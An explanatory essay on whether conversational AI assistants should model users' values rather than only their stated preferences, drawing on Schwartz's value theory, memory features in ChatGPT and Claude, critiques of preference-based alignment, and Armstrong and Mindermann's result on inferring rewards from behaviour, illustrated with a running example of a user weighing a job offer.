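# How dialogue systems might infer users' values beyond stated preferences

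## What would it mean for a dialogue system to know a user's values?

A dialogue system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Many such systems keep a record of each user to tailor their replies, and the record consists largely of facts and preferences, such as where the user lives and what they like to eat. In *Towards a Dialogue System That Can Take Interlocutors' Values into Account*, Zenimoto (2024), a doctoral student at Nagoya University, observed that many systems represent a person only through simplified sentences such as "I like cooking". He argued that systems that are to coexist with people should also consider a person's values, including "their way of thinking and perceiving things".

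His two-page position paper presents plans rather than results. He plans to build a system that elicits values by working questions naturally into a chat, and to develop a method for finding values in narratives, which are people's accounts of their experiences or thoughts, usually with events, motives and some evaluation. Elicitation means getting a person to express values by asking, directly or indirectly. Finding values in narratives requires inference, which means concluding what people value from things they said or did for another purpose. Someone who describes a bad holiday, for example, wants to talk about the holiday but reveals values in the process.

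### One liking, several values

If a user called Ruth has told her assistant that she likes cooking and asks what to make on Sunday, the best answer depends on why she likes it. If cooking is how she looks after her family, a good answer is a dish that feeds six, that the children can help with, and that goes into the oven early enough for her to sit down with everyone. If she wants to become very good at cooking, that dish would bore her, and she would get more from a croissant recipe that explains why the butter leaks out. If she cooks to spend less, a big pot of beans that also covers Monday's and Tuesday's lunches would be better than either. Her stated preference is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show the assistant which dish would suit her.

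The gap widens when the conversation moves away from food. If Ruth later asks whether to take a better-paid job with evening shifts, her liking for cooking is barely relevant. Her concern about money would favor taking the job, but her concern for her family would count against it.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, or a liking for something. It becomes a stated preference when the user expresses it in a request, a setting or a remark. A value, such as security or independence, is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge options. A way of reasoning is how a person gets from beliefs and values to a judgment or choice, including habits and errors. Two people who put family first might decide differently about the evening shifts, because one draws up a budget and the other goes by what her mother would have done. Zenimoto's phrase combines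 values and ways of reasoning, but a system could infer one correctly and not the other.

### What systems store about their users

A user model is whatever a system stores or computes about a particular user and uses to shape its replies. The first neural chatbots barely had one, since they typically produced each reply from the recent dialogue alone. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced plain-text profiles. For its dataset, PersonaChat, crowdworkers invented 1,155 characters and described each in at least five short sentences. One sample character is a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. Other workers then chatted in random pairs, each playing one of the characters, and produced 10,907 conversations.

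One of the models that Zhang and colleagues built on this data shows how a profile can steer a reply. The model turns the conversation so far into a vector *q* and each profile sentence into a vector *pᵢ*. It measures how similar *q* is to every *pᵢ*, converts the similarities into weights *sᵢ* that add up to one, and computes

*q*⁺ = *q* + Σ *sᵢpᵢ*

It then ranks the candidate replies by their similarity to *q*⁺. A sentence about cooking will tend to affect this ranking most when the conversation is already about food. It would probably have little effect when Ruth asks about evening shifts, where a value would be useful.

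The characters were also collections of unconnected facts. One has been to Mexico four times this year and hates Mexican food, and his profile doesn't explain why he keeps going. Researchers also didn't mainly use such profiles to describe users. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the partner's profile as well as the speaker's own, but *Partner Matters!* (2021) notes that most studies focused on the persona of the speaker about to reply and rarely considered the partner's.

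Later work extracts the user model from what real people say about themselves. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, a doctoral thesis at Radboud University (Joko, 2026), crowdworkers wrote both sides of 1,406 conversations, drawing on their own tastes instead of an invented character's. A language model coached them on what the assistant might ask next. After each session, a language model extracted the worker's preferences as pairs of a category (allergy, cuisine, diet) and an entry under it, and the worker checked them, which yielded 11,215 preferences in total. When given this "preference memory", a model used what people had disclosed more accurately than when given the full transcripts of earlier sessions, from which it struggled to recall preferences. Short, organized records evidently help. Such a record could easily hold Ruth's diet, but it would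 need a new category for her reasons for cooking.

Commercial assistants acquired memory over the same years. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024. These were a list of separate notes, which the system wrote mostly on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and composes memories without any request. The 2026 version relies on that process and keeps a broad summary continually up to date. By late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct the summary, though it does not list everything that may influence a reply. Anthropic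 has gone in a similar direction. In August, McNeal (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* that Claude now adds topics to memory during a conversation instead of summarizing it afterwards, and that users can switch sensitive topics on or off.

OpenAI evaluates this memory on how well ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and stays accurate as time passes. Its standard example of a preference is "I'm vegetarian". According to OpenAI's scores, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are large gains in remembering users' preferences and circumstances, but a system could score perfectly on all three measures without being able to identify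 why Ruth cooks.

Even so, memories already contain more than what users like. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 saved ChatGPT memories from people who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. The researchers found no explicit request for ChatGPT to remember anything in 96% of cases. They judged that 52% of the memories held psychological information, and concluded that ChatGPT may record "how the user thinks and feels" as well as who the user is. One memory describes a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions, which is close to a way of reasoning.

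Values themselves are rarer. Among the psychological memories, 73% expressed desires, which include preferences, wishes and goals. Only 11% expressed beliefs, the category in which Dash and colleagues put values, along with people's self-concepts and their views of reality. Beliefs therefore made up about 6% of all the memories, and values must be a smaller share, since the category also covers beliefs that aren't values. The researchers' own example is a user who relies on ChatGPT for advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short. Some memories also go beyond the evidence. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess. The data come from the older list of saved notes, so the proportions may differ in the summaries that ChatGPT now writes. Still, they suggest that Zenimoto's contrast has weakened since 2024 but not disappeared.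 Assistants do record remarks about what matters to people, but as separate sentences that don't show which concerns outweigh others.

### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Weighing concerns against each other requires a common list of them and a scale. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed both, and he summarizes the theory in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021). He treats values as mental representations of the goals people need to cope with three universal requirements: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. Because everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in all cultures to recognize the values on his list.

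The original theory has ten values, which a refined version divides into 19. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with values that a person can pursue in the same action next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. The rows below follow the circle, so the last row is adjacent to the first.

| Basic value | Goal | Divisions in the 19-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
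| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | None |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | None |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | None |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal; rules |
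| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

The refined version also adds face (protecting one's public image) between power and security, and humility between conformity and benevolence. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict in two broad ways. Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, which favour change, conflict with security, tradition and conformity. Power and achievement, which serve a person's own interests, conflict with benevolence and universalism, which serve other people's.

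If a behavior or attitude is associated with one value, its link to the other values usually weakens gradually in both directions around Schwartz's circle of values. Religiosity, for instance, is most strongly tied to tradition and least to hedonism. Evidence that someone holds one value is therefore usually weaker evidence that they hold its neighbors and, if anything, evidence against their holding the opposite values. Schwartz also holds that the circle is a continuum, which researchers may divide into as many or as few values as suits them. The number 19 reflects how finely people reliably distinguish between values.

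### From answers to a value profile

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures the 19 values with 57 items, three for each value. Each item is a one-sentence portrait of an imaginary person. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one for the nature division of universalism: "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents mark how much they resemble the person described. Schwartz prefers this indirect form to asking people to rate words such as "equality", because people who have never put their values into abstract terms can still recognize themselves in someone else. Nine in ten respondents finish within about eight minutes.

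*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes the usual scoring. Each answer is a number from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researcher averages the three answers for each value, then subtracts the respondent's overall average, a step that psychologists call centering:

centered score = average for the value − average of all 57 answers

Suppose Ruth's 57 answers add up to 245. Her overall average is 245 ÷ 57, or 4.30, and her scores for three of the values are as follows.

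| Value | Ruth's answers | Average | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | +1.37 |
| Security: personal | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | +0.37 |
| Achievement | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | −0.63 |

Her 19 centered scores make up her value profile, which shows how important each value is to her relative to her other values. Achievement matters less to her than most of the other values do, but her negative score for it does not mean that she objects to success. Her answers about achievement lie near the middle of the scale.

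The subtraction adjusts for differences in how people use rating scales. A second respondent, Paul, agrees readily with everything, and his answers add up to 291, an average of 5.11. If he too averages 4.67 on personal security, his centered score is −0.44. The same raw score therefore places security above average among Ruth's priorities but below average among Paul's. Schwartz argues for relative scores on the grounds that behavior depends on trade-offs between values, and Ruth's job offer, with its extra pay and lost evenings, involves such a trade-off.

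However, centering can give the same profile to a person who cares intensely about nearly everything and one who is lukewarm throughout, because the 19 centered scores always add up to zero. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* cites recent criticism of centering and repeats its tests with the raw scores as a check. Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), recommends centering for some analyses and not for others.

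The PVQ-RR also has only three items per value. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.72 across the 19 values, with a range of 0.48 to 0.84, where 1 would mean that the items for a value agree perfectly. All 19 values emerged as distinct in 65% of 90 samples of respondents. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* credits the theory with validation in more than 80 countries but describes the results from Chinese samples as inconsistent. PVQ-RR scores are therefore a good but imprecise standard for grading a system's guesses.

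### What the questionnaire leaves out

Schwartz designed the portraits to avoid naming any context because he defines basic values as holding across situations. He accepts that people's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones, and researchers can reword the instructions to ask about work or family. An ordinary profile would not show that Ruth puts caring first at home and achievement first in the office. An assistant that helps her with both a family dinner and a performance review would need to know that.

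Ruth's profile also leaves out her reasons. It records that caring ranks high for her, but not how she came to see things that way or what she thinks caring for someone requires. It does not even settle the question about Sunday's dinner, because we can know a person's values without knowing which of them explains a given preference. Ruth may value her family above everything and still cook mainly to save money.

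Another difficulty is that thrift is not on Schwartz's list. Ruth may save money to feel safe, which would count as personal security, or so that she can one day quit her job, which looks more like self-direction. Or she may think waste is wrong. Other researchers have drawn up different lists. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compares Schwartz's questionnaire with a survey of 18 values, including religiosity, belonging and social support, and with a test that asks people to divide points between themselves and a stranger. That test measures values through choices rather than portraits.

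A questionnaire also cannot follow up. Zenimoto wants to gather values in conversation because questionnaires make it difficult to explore a person's answers in depth, and interviews, which can explore them, put a considerable burden on the interviewer. A system already chatting with Ruth about Sunday could ask her what she likes about cooking.

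## Why model values rather than take stated preferences at their word?

Asking Ruth about her values takes up her time, and inferring them risks getting her wrong. A simpler assistant would avoid both by acting only on what she has already said she wants. Career advice is a harder test of that policy than Sunday's dinner. Suppose Ruth writes that she wants to earn more and asks whether to accept another employer's offer of 15% more pay for a job with three evening shifts a week. An assistant that went by her stated preference alone would tell her to accept, because the job pays more.

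Most of the debate about whether this is good enough comes from AI alignment, the project of making AI systems reliably act on people's values. Alignment researchers usually ask how to train one model to serve everybody, whereas a user model describes one person. But many of their arguments are about what a preference can and cannot represent, and those apply to Ruth too.

### Preferentism

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on preferences, which it calls the preferentist approach. It describes this approach as a cluster of four theses, at least two of which most alignment methods assume.

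| Subject | Thesis |
|---|---|
| How people behave | People approximately maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent |
| What rationality is | Rational agents maximize expected utility, and developers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard |
| Serving one person | An aligned system acts so as to maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences |
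| Serving many people | An aligned system acts so as to maximize the satisfaction of their combined preferences |

The theses about behavior and about serving one person matter most for Ruth's assistant. In machine learning, researchers usually express the thesis about behavior as a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* E[*U*(*c*)])

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability that a person makes choice *c*, and E[*U*(*c*)] is its expected utility, a measure of how good the outcome is likely to be by the person's own standards. The parameter *β* sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If the new job's expected utility exceeds that of Ruth's current job by 1, the formula gives her a 50% chance of choosing it when *β* is 0, 73% when *β* is 1, and 95% when *β* is 3.

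Researchers then use the formula in reverse to estimate the utilities that would make people's choices or stated preferences likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, works this way. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers in a way that predicts those comparisons, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. The formula reduces everything Ruth cares about in a job to a single number for that job.

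### How often preferences stand in for values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how alignment researchers treat values in practice. They started from four highly cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as fixed.

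They found that 79% of the papers did not define or describe what they meant by values. Most (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% based values on principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% used utility maximization. Many used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably.

Some of these figures are less striking given how the papers were sampled. All four starting papers concern training models on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them would tend to focus on preferences whatever the rest of the field was doing. RLHF also involves utility maximization, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge.

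The annotators gave the same answer 85.5% of the time on preferences versus principles, 75.1% on whether a paper defines value, and only 52.8% on whether its account of values was "thin" (purely evaluative and calculating) or "thick" (descriptive and set in a social context). Their finding that 66% of accounts were thin and 3% thick therefore deserves little weight.

The audit establishes that researchers in an influential part of the field habitually use preferences in place of values without defining values. This would be harmless if a preference carried the same information as the value behind it.

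### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a person's ranking of two options might reflect a disposition to choose one of them, a liking for it, or a considered judgment in its favor, but that the ranking never includes the person's reasons. Ruth could have various reasons for wanting to earn more, just as she could for liking to cook. She might be worried about the rent, she might hope to quit and work for herself in two years, or her brother-in-law might keep mentioning his salary.

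*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases like the last of these, arguing that preferences mix values indiscriminately with social pressure, addiction and passing fads. When someone puts career ahead of relationships, the ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from other people's expectations. Economists have proposed fixes, such as excluding choices that people make while addicted, or "laundering" preferences by correcting them for bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide which conditions distort a choice, and that preferences offer no basis for deciding.

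This argument counts more against relying on rankings than against relying on what people write. In RLHF, the training data may include only which of two answers a person picked. Ruth can write that she wants more money so that she can stop worrying about the rent, which is still a stated preference but includes her reason. The argument therefore supports having an assistant record Ruth's reasons and ask for them when she leaves them out, but it doesn't show that the assistant should infer them.

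People may also have no preference until someone asks for one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and they propose modeling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. Ruth would first judge the job separately on each thing she cares about, such as its pay, its effect on family dinners and how interesting the work is. She would then weigh these judgments against one another as far as she could, in a way that depends on the situation. She would have a preference between the jobs only after this weighing, and would then act on it. People needn't repeat all three stages every time, because the result can become a habit.

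If this is roughly right, the conversation can affect the answer. An assistant that opened with a table of salaries might lead Ruth to give pay more weight than she otherwise would, then record the result as her preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a developer who measures success only by whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot tell a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want. People also adapt their preferences to what is available, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, citing Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Someone who has never had regular hours, for example, may have stopped hoping for them.

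Values may have the same problem. They probably change more slowly than opinions about a particular job, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people revise them too, sometimes deliberately, as when they adopt a new way of life. A person who has never put her values into words might also construct an answer on the spot when an assistant asks about them.

Behavior alone cannot show what someone values, so watching what Ruth does instead of listening to her wouldn't settle the matter. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews a long line of research on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. People's circumstances also often constrain their actions. If Ruth has worked weekends for years, she may do it to pay the rent rather than because she loves the work.

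### Hard choices and new situations

People can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good, which philosophers call a preferential gap. One way to detect a gap is to improve one option slightly. If Ruth were indifferent between her two jobs, an extra $10 a week at one would make her prefer it, so if she still can't choose, she has a gap.

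A utility function assigns every option a number, so it can't leave two options unranked. Li cites a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. Decision theorists dispute whether a fully rational agent could have them, but Ruth's assistant doesn't depend on the answer, because the people it serves do have them.

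Richer formats can represent a gap, for example by keeping a separate score for each value or giving an option a range of utilities instead of a single number. But switching from preferences to values does not remove the difficulty. On her questionnaire, Ruth scored +1.37 for caring and +0.37 for personal security. A system could easily turn these scores back into a utility function by multiplying each one by how well a job serves that value and adding up the results. Choosing the job with the highest total would hide the gap just as thoroughly.

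The last argument is that stated preferences may not carry over to new situations, as when the assistant could infer little about evening shifts from Ruth's tastes in food. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system is unlikely to predict what someone would want among unfamiliar options, in a way that person would endorse, unless it represents why they prefer one option to another. They make a similar point about RLHF. The people who compare answers usually judge one kind of goodness in one context, such as how well a reply follows instructions, so the learned score is a poor guide elsewhere.

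They still see a use for preferences. In narrow settings like buying groceries, planning a trip or solving math homework, people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a system can reasonably learn those trade-offs as a single score. Career decisions are different because they affect many parts of a life at once. If Ruth told her assistant three years ago that she never wanted to work evenings, she may have said it because she had a baby, who is now at school. If the assistant had recorded her reason, it could tell that the preference might no longer hold.

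This is the best argument for modeling values, but it is still a prediction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one thesis, and they report no experiment comparing advice based on preferences with advice based on values.

### Thicker models of value

Edelman and colleagues think that replacing thin preferences with values stored as text, such as "User values family", fails for a different reason. Text can hold almost anything, including slogans, and it doesn't determine how to apply a value. If a developer instructs a model to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the model might supply the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts, and each response could count as helpful. Similarly, putting family first could mean that a parent should take a better-paid job to provide for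 their children or turn it down to be home for meals with them. In a long conversation, the text may also record suggestions from the assistant that the user merely went along with.

One proposed alternative is to use "thick models of value", structured representations that limit what can count as a value without dictating which values anyone should hold, much as a grammar constrains sentences without choosing what people say. A designer might restrict values to criteria that are part of living well, require a link to real situations or practices, test whether a value holds up from several perspectives, or check whether it improves on the one it replaces. When a user expresses interest in "healthy living", an assistant with such a model might find out whether they mean energy and enjoyment or better test results.

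Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had already worked out one such format. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something the person wants to honor or cherish.

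Klingefjord and colleagues ask what a person pays attention to when making a choice. They call each criterion an attentional policy, discard those that are purely instrumental, and define a value as a set of the remaining policies that the person often uses together in the same kind of choice. They then write the set on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. For Ruth, an interviewer might begin with the last time she turned down extra work. Perhaps she considered whether the shift ended before the last bus, whether she would be there when her children felt like talking, and whether anyone would be rushing through dinner. The bus criterion is instrumental, but the other two could go on a card, and a system could learn far more from them about how she judges evening shifts than it could from the word "family".

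A chatbot drew up such cards by interviewing a representative sample of 500 Americans about how a model should respond to three divisive questions. Afterward, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, which is encouraging evidence that people recognize themselves in the format. However, Klingefjord and colleagues were pooling many people's values to guide one model's behavior. The 89.1% figure does not measure whether a card predicts its owner's choices or improves the advice she gets.

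Their definition also differs from Schwartz's in ways that matter for career advice. Schwartz's values hold across situations, while Klingefjord and colleagues regard values as highly contextual, which makes their cards more specific but possibly harder to transfer from a kitchen to an office. Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of a merely instrumental aim that an interviewer might exclude, whereas Schwartz's questionnaire includes a similar value, power over resources. To help Ruth, a career adviser needs to know her practical constraints, such as money and the time of the last bus, as well as her values.

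Edelman and colleagues, who advocate thick models, describe them as "still mostly theoretical" with few implementations. They also warn that an assistant that tries to infer a user's "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto the user's behavior. *Full-Stack Alignment* is not independent support for the critique of preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, because Zhi-Xuan and Franklin co-wrote both papers, the first with Klingefjord, Lowe, Edelman and others, and the second with Carroll and Ashton.

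### What a good assistant would do

Rejecting preferentism does not require profiling users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on those norms. A general-purpose assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant does not presume certainty about a person's preferences and values, or extend them from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and remains agnostic about which option is best. It understands and respects the person's values and leaves them room to change. It also respects other people's values, and might refuse a request to harm someone.

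Meeting this ideal does require some knowledge of the individual. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a system would still have to learn each user's preferences, and they hope that richer models of human decision-making will yield well-calibrated estimates of users' goals. But a human career counselor can understand what matters to a client by listening for an hour, without scoring the client on 19 values or keeping the scores for next year. The ideal sets a standard for how the assistant treats Ruth but doesn't specify what it should store about her.

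Later papers have also built on the critique in ways that require no profile. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) holds that preferences are proxies for values, norms and reasons but cannot be the target themselves. *Position* (2026) cites the critique approvingly but argues that developers should prioritize a non-negotiable "objective floor", even though this would rule out a great many preferences that people actually have. Both papers are about what AI systems in general should aim for, and neither depends on knowing what Ruth in particular values.

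### The case for taking people at their word

The arguments so far show that preferences are incomplete evidence of what a person wants from life, but not that a system's guess about that person's values is better evidence. Stated preferences also have several practical advantages over such a guess.

Stated preferences can be checked against the record. If Ruth wrote that she doesn't want to work past eight, the assistant can show her the sentence. But no single sentence would settle whether she ranks security above independence. The assistant would have to infer a motive from a remark, a value from the motive, and then the value's importance relative to others. If each of these three steps were right four times in five, the whole inference would be right only about half the time.

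Ruth also controls what she states. She can tell a career assistant about her salary and keep quiet about her marriage. An assistant that infers values may infer something she chose not to disclose, and whoever runs the assistant may then know it too. Lang (2025) addresses the objection that personalized AI advisers could manipulate their users where power is unequal in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, a reply to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz. He answers that his design, if honored, should rule out interference by third parties, but a user can't easily tell whether a company honors it. Relying on stated preferences gives a would-be manipulator less information about the user, though it doesn't prevent manipulation.

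An assistant can also respect Ruth's stated wish to finish by eight without relying on a psychological theory. A system that models values has to decide what values there are, and researchers disagree about that. Smart and colleagues, who are strongly critical of preferences, also fault Schwartz's theory as individualistic and prefer to see values as products of particular cultural circumstances.

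Edelman and colleagues dispute this advantage. A system could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing among them already requires some idea of what people value. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, for instance, an interviewer has to know that a conflict between honesty and kindness would be revealing. This is a good objection to learning a person's preferences from a long series of comparisons, but it has less force when the user raises the subject, as Ruth did with the evening shifts. When an assistant does need to ask a follow-up question about a job, ordinary knowledge of what people want from jobs is usually enough to choose one.

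Finally, stated preferences are easier to correct than inferred values. If Ruth no longer minds evenings, she can say so, and the assistant can replace one line. To correct an inferred value, she would have to notice that it was affecting the advice, understand the category and dispute the assistant's judgment of her character. Values are useful in new situations because they apply broadly, but for the same reason errors about them do more harm. A mistake about whether she likes mushrooms spoils a dinner, whereas a mistaken belief that she craves security could bias advice about jobs, savings and where to live.

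Cameron Pattison, of Vanderbilt University, also defends preferences on principle. He argues that preference-based alignment has "a robust normative foundation". Critics object that it has no fixed principles, settles trade-offs case by case and keeps updating, but he considers these strengths when a society is trying to make moral progress under complexity and disagreement. He is writing about how to steer AI, not about user models, but the argument also applies to individuals. Ruth can decide about this job, see how the first month goes and change her mind, without deciding how much her family matters relative to money in general. An assistant that follows her stated preferences also avoids paternalistically overruling her for the sake of values it has attributed to her.

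### Two assistants and one job offer

Suppose that, under the new contract, the employer will also pay for a training course, and Ruth must repay the cost if she leaves within three years.

An assistant that relies on stated preferences would ask Ruth what she requires. She says she wants at least 10% more pay and two free weeknights. The offer meets both requirements, so the assistant recommends it and can show her exactly why. But if Ruth wants the money so that she can leave and work for herself in two years, the clause defeats the purpose of the raise, so the recommendation is poor advice even though the offer meets every preference she stated.

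A second assistant has read months of her chats and noticed that she saves diligently and often asks about budgets. If it infers that she values independence, it will warn her about the clause. But the same evidence also fits someone who values security. If the assistant infers that instead, it might present three years with one employer as an attraction. Its advice would then be worse than the first assistant's, because it would give her a mistaken reason to accept.

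Either assistant could avoid the mistake by asking what the extra money is for. Ruth would then state her preference and the reason for it, and she could check, control and correct that answer like any other. For a user who can answer, one well-chosen question provides much of what a model of her values is meant to provide. An inferred value might still help the assistant choose the question. If it tentatively infers that Ruth wants independence, for example, it has a good reason to ask how long she plans to stay.

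Many people who ask for career advice can't state a preference so readily. If Ruth had written only that she felt stuck and didn't know what she wanted, the first assistant would have had no preference to satisfy. The second could have reminded her that she sounded happiest when describing the weeks she set her own hours, and asked whether that was a coincidence.

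## Can a system tell how someone reasons from what they value?

An assistant that infers a user's values from what she does must also judge how well she pursues them. Suppose that every Sunday Ruth books a gym class for Tuesday evening, then stays at home. She may value comfort and plan well, since booking is free and lets her go if she has the energy. Or she may value health and plan badly, meaning to go every time but failing to follow through. The assistant should leave her alone in the first case, but might suggest a class before work in the second. Her bookings and attendance are the same either way, so the assistant can't infer what she values without assuming something about how she reasons, or infer how she reasons without assuming something about what she values.

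### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this problem mathematically. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, which means estimating what people want from how they behave. They describe a person with three objects. The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The policy *π* specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

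*p*(*R*) = *π*

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. More observation wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

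The table applies their construction to Ruth, who books on Sunday and stays at home on Tuesday. A minus sign in front of a planner means the planner reverses the reward function before planning.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and outputs her actual behavior | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts out of habit |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wanted both to book and to stay at home |
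| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
| *p*: pursues rewards but gives in to the sofa | *R*: favors health | She wants to be healthy and plans badly |
| −*p*: the same planner, reversed | −*R*: favors ill health | She wants to be unhealthy, pursues health by mistake and fails at that too |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The last pair fits because the two reversals cancel out:

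(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

Opposite rewards can also plausibly explain the same act. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his cards are better. These two reward functions are exact negatives of each other for this hand. An observer could tell them apart from how she reached her decision, but not from the decision itself.

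### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy and takes only one short instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because a programmer can build each of them from the policy in a few more lines of code.

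The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one, so Occam's razor can't distinguish a Ruth who wants health from a Ruth who wants illness. This holds even if the sensible pair is simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is complex, because it would have to specify the size of every human bias, for example that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the right pair had the shortest description.

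People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. In their view, nobody could derive these assumptions from observation alone. A language model trained on human writing has presumably learned many of them and is unlikely to infer that Ruth wants to be ill. But they would help it less in choosing between comfort and health, where sensible people could disagree. The assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behavior.

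### Assumptions about human error

The simplest assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which treats every departure from what people want as a random slip. A system that relies on it mistakes a persistent error for a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behavior well and still fail to identify what they value.

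Evans and colleagues therefore built two kinds of error into their model. People may have false beliefs, and their plans may be inconsistent over time. They model the second with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how impatient the person is. If *k* is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person would rather wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Ruth may be doing the same when she books on Sunday and stays at home on Tuesday.

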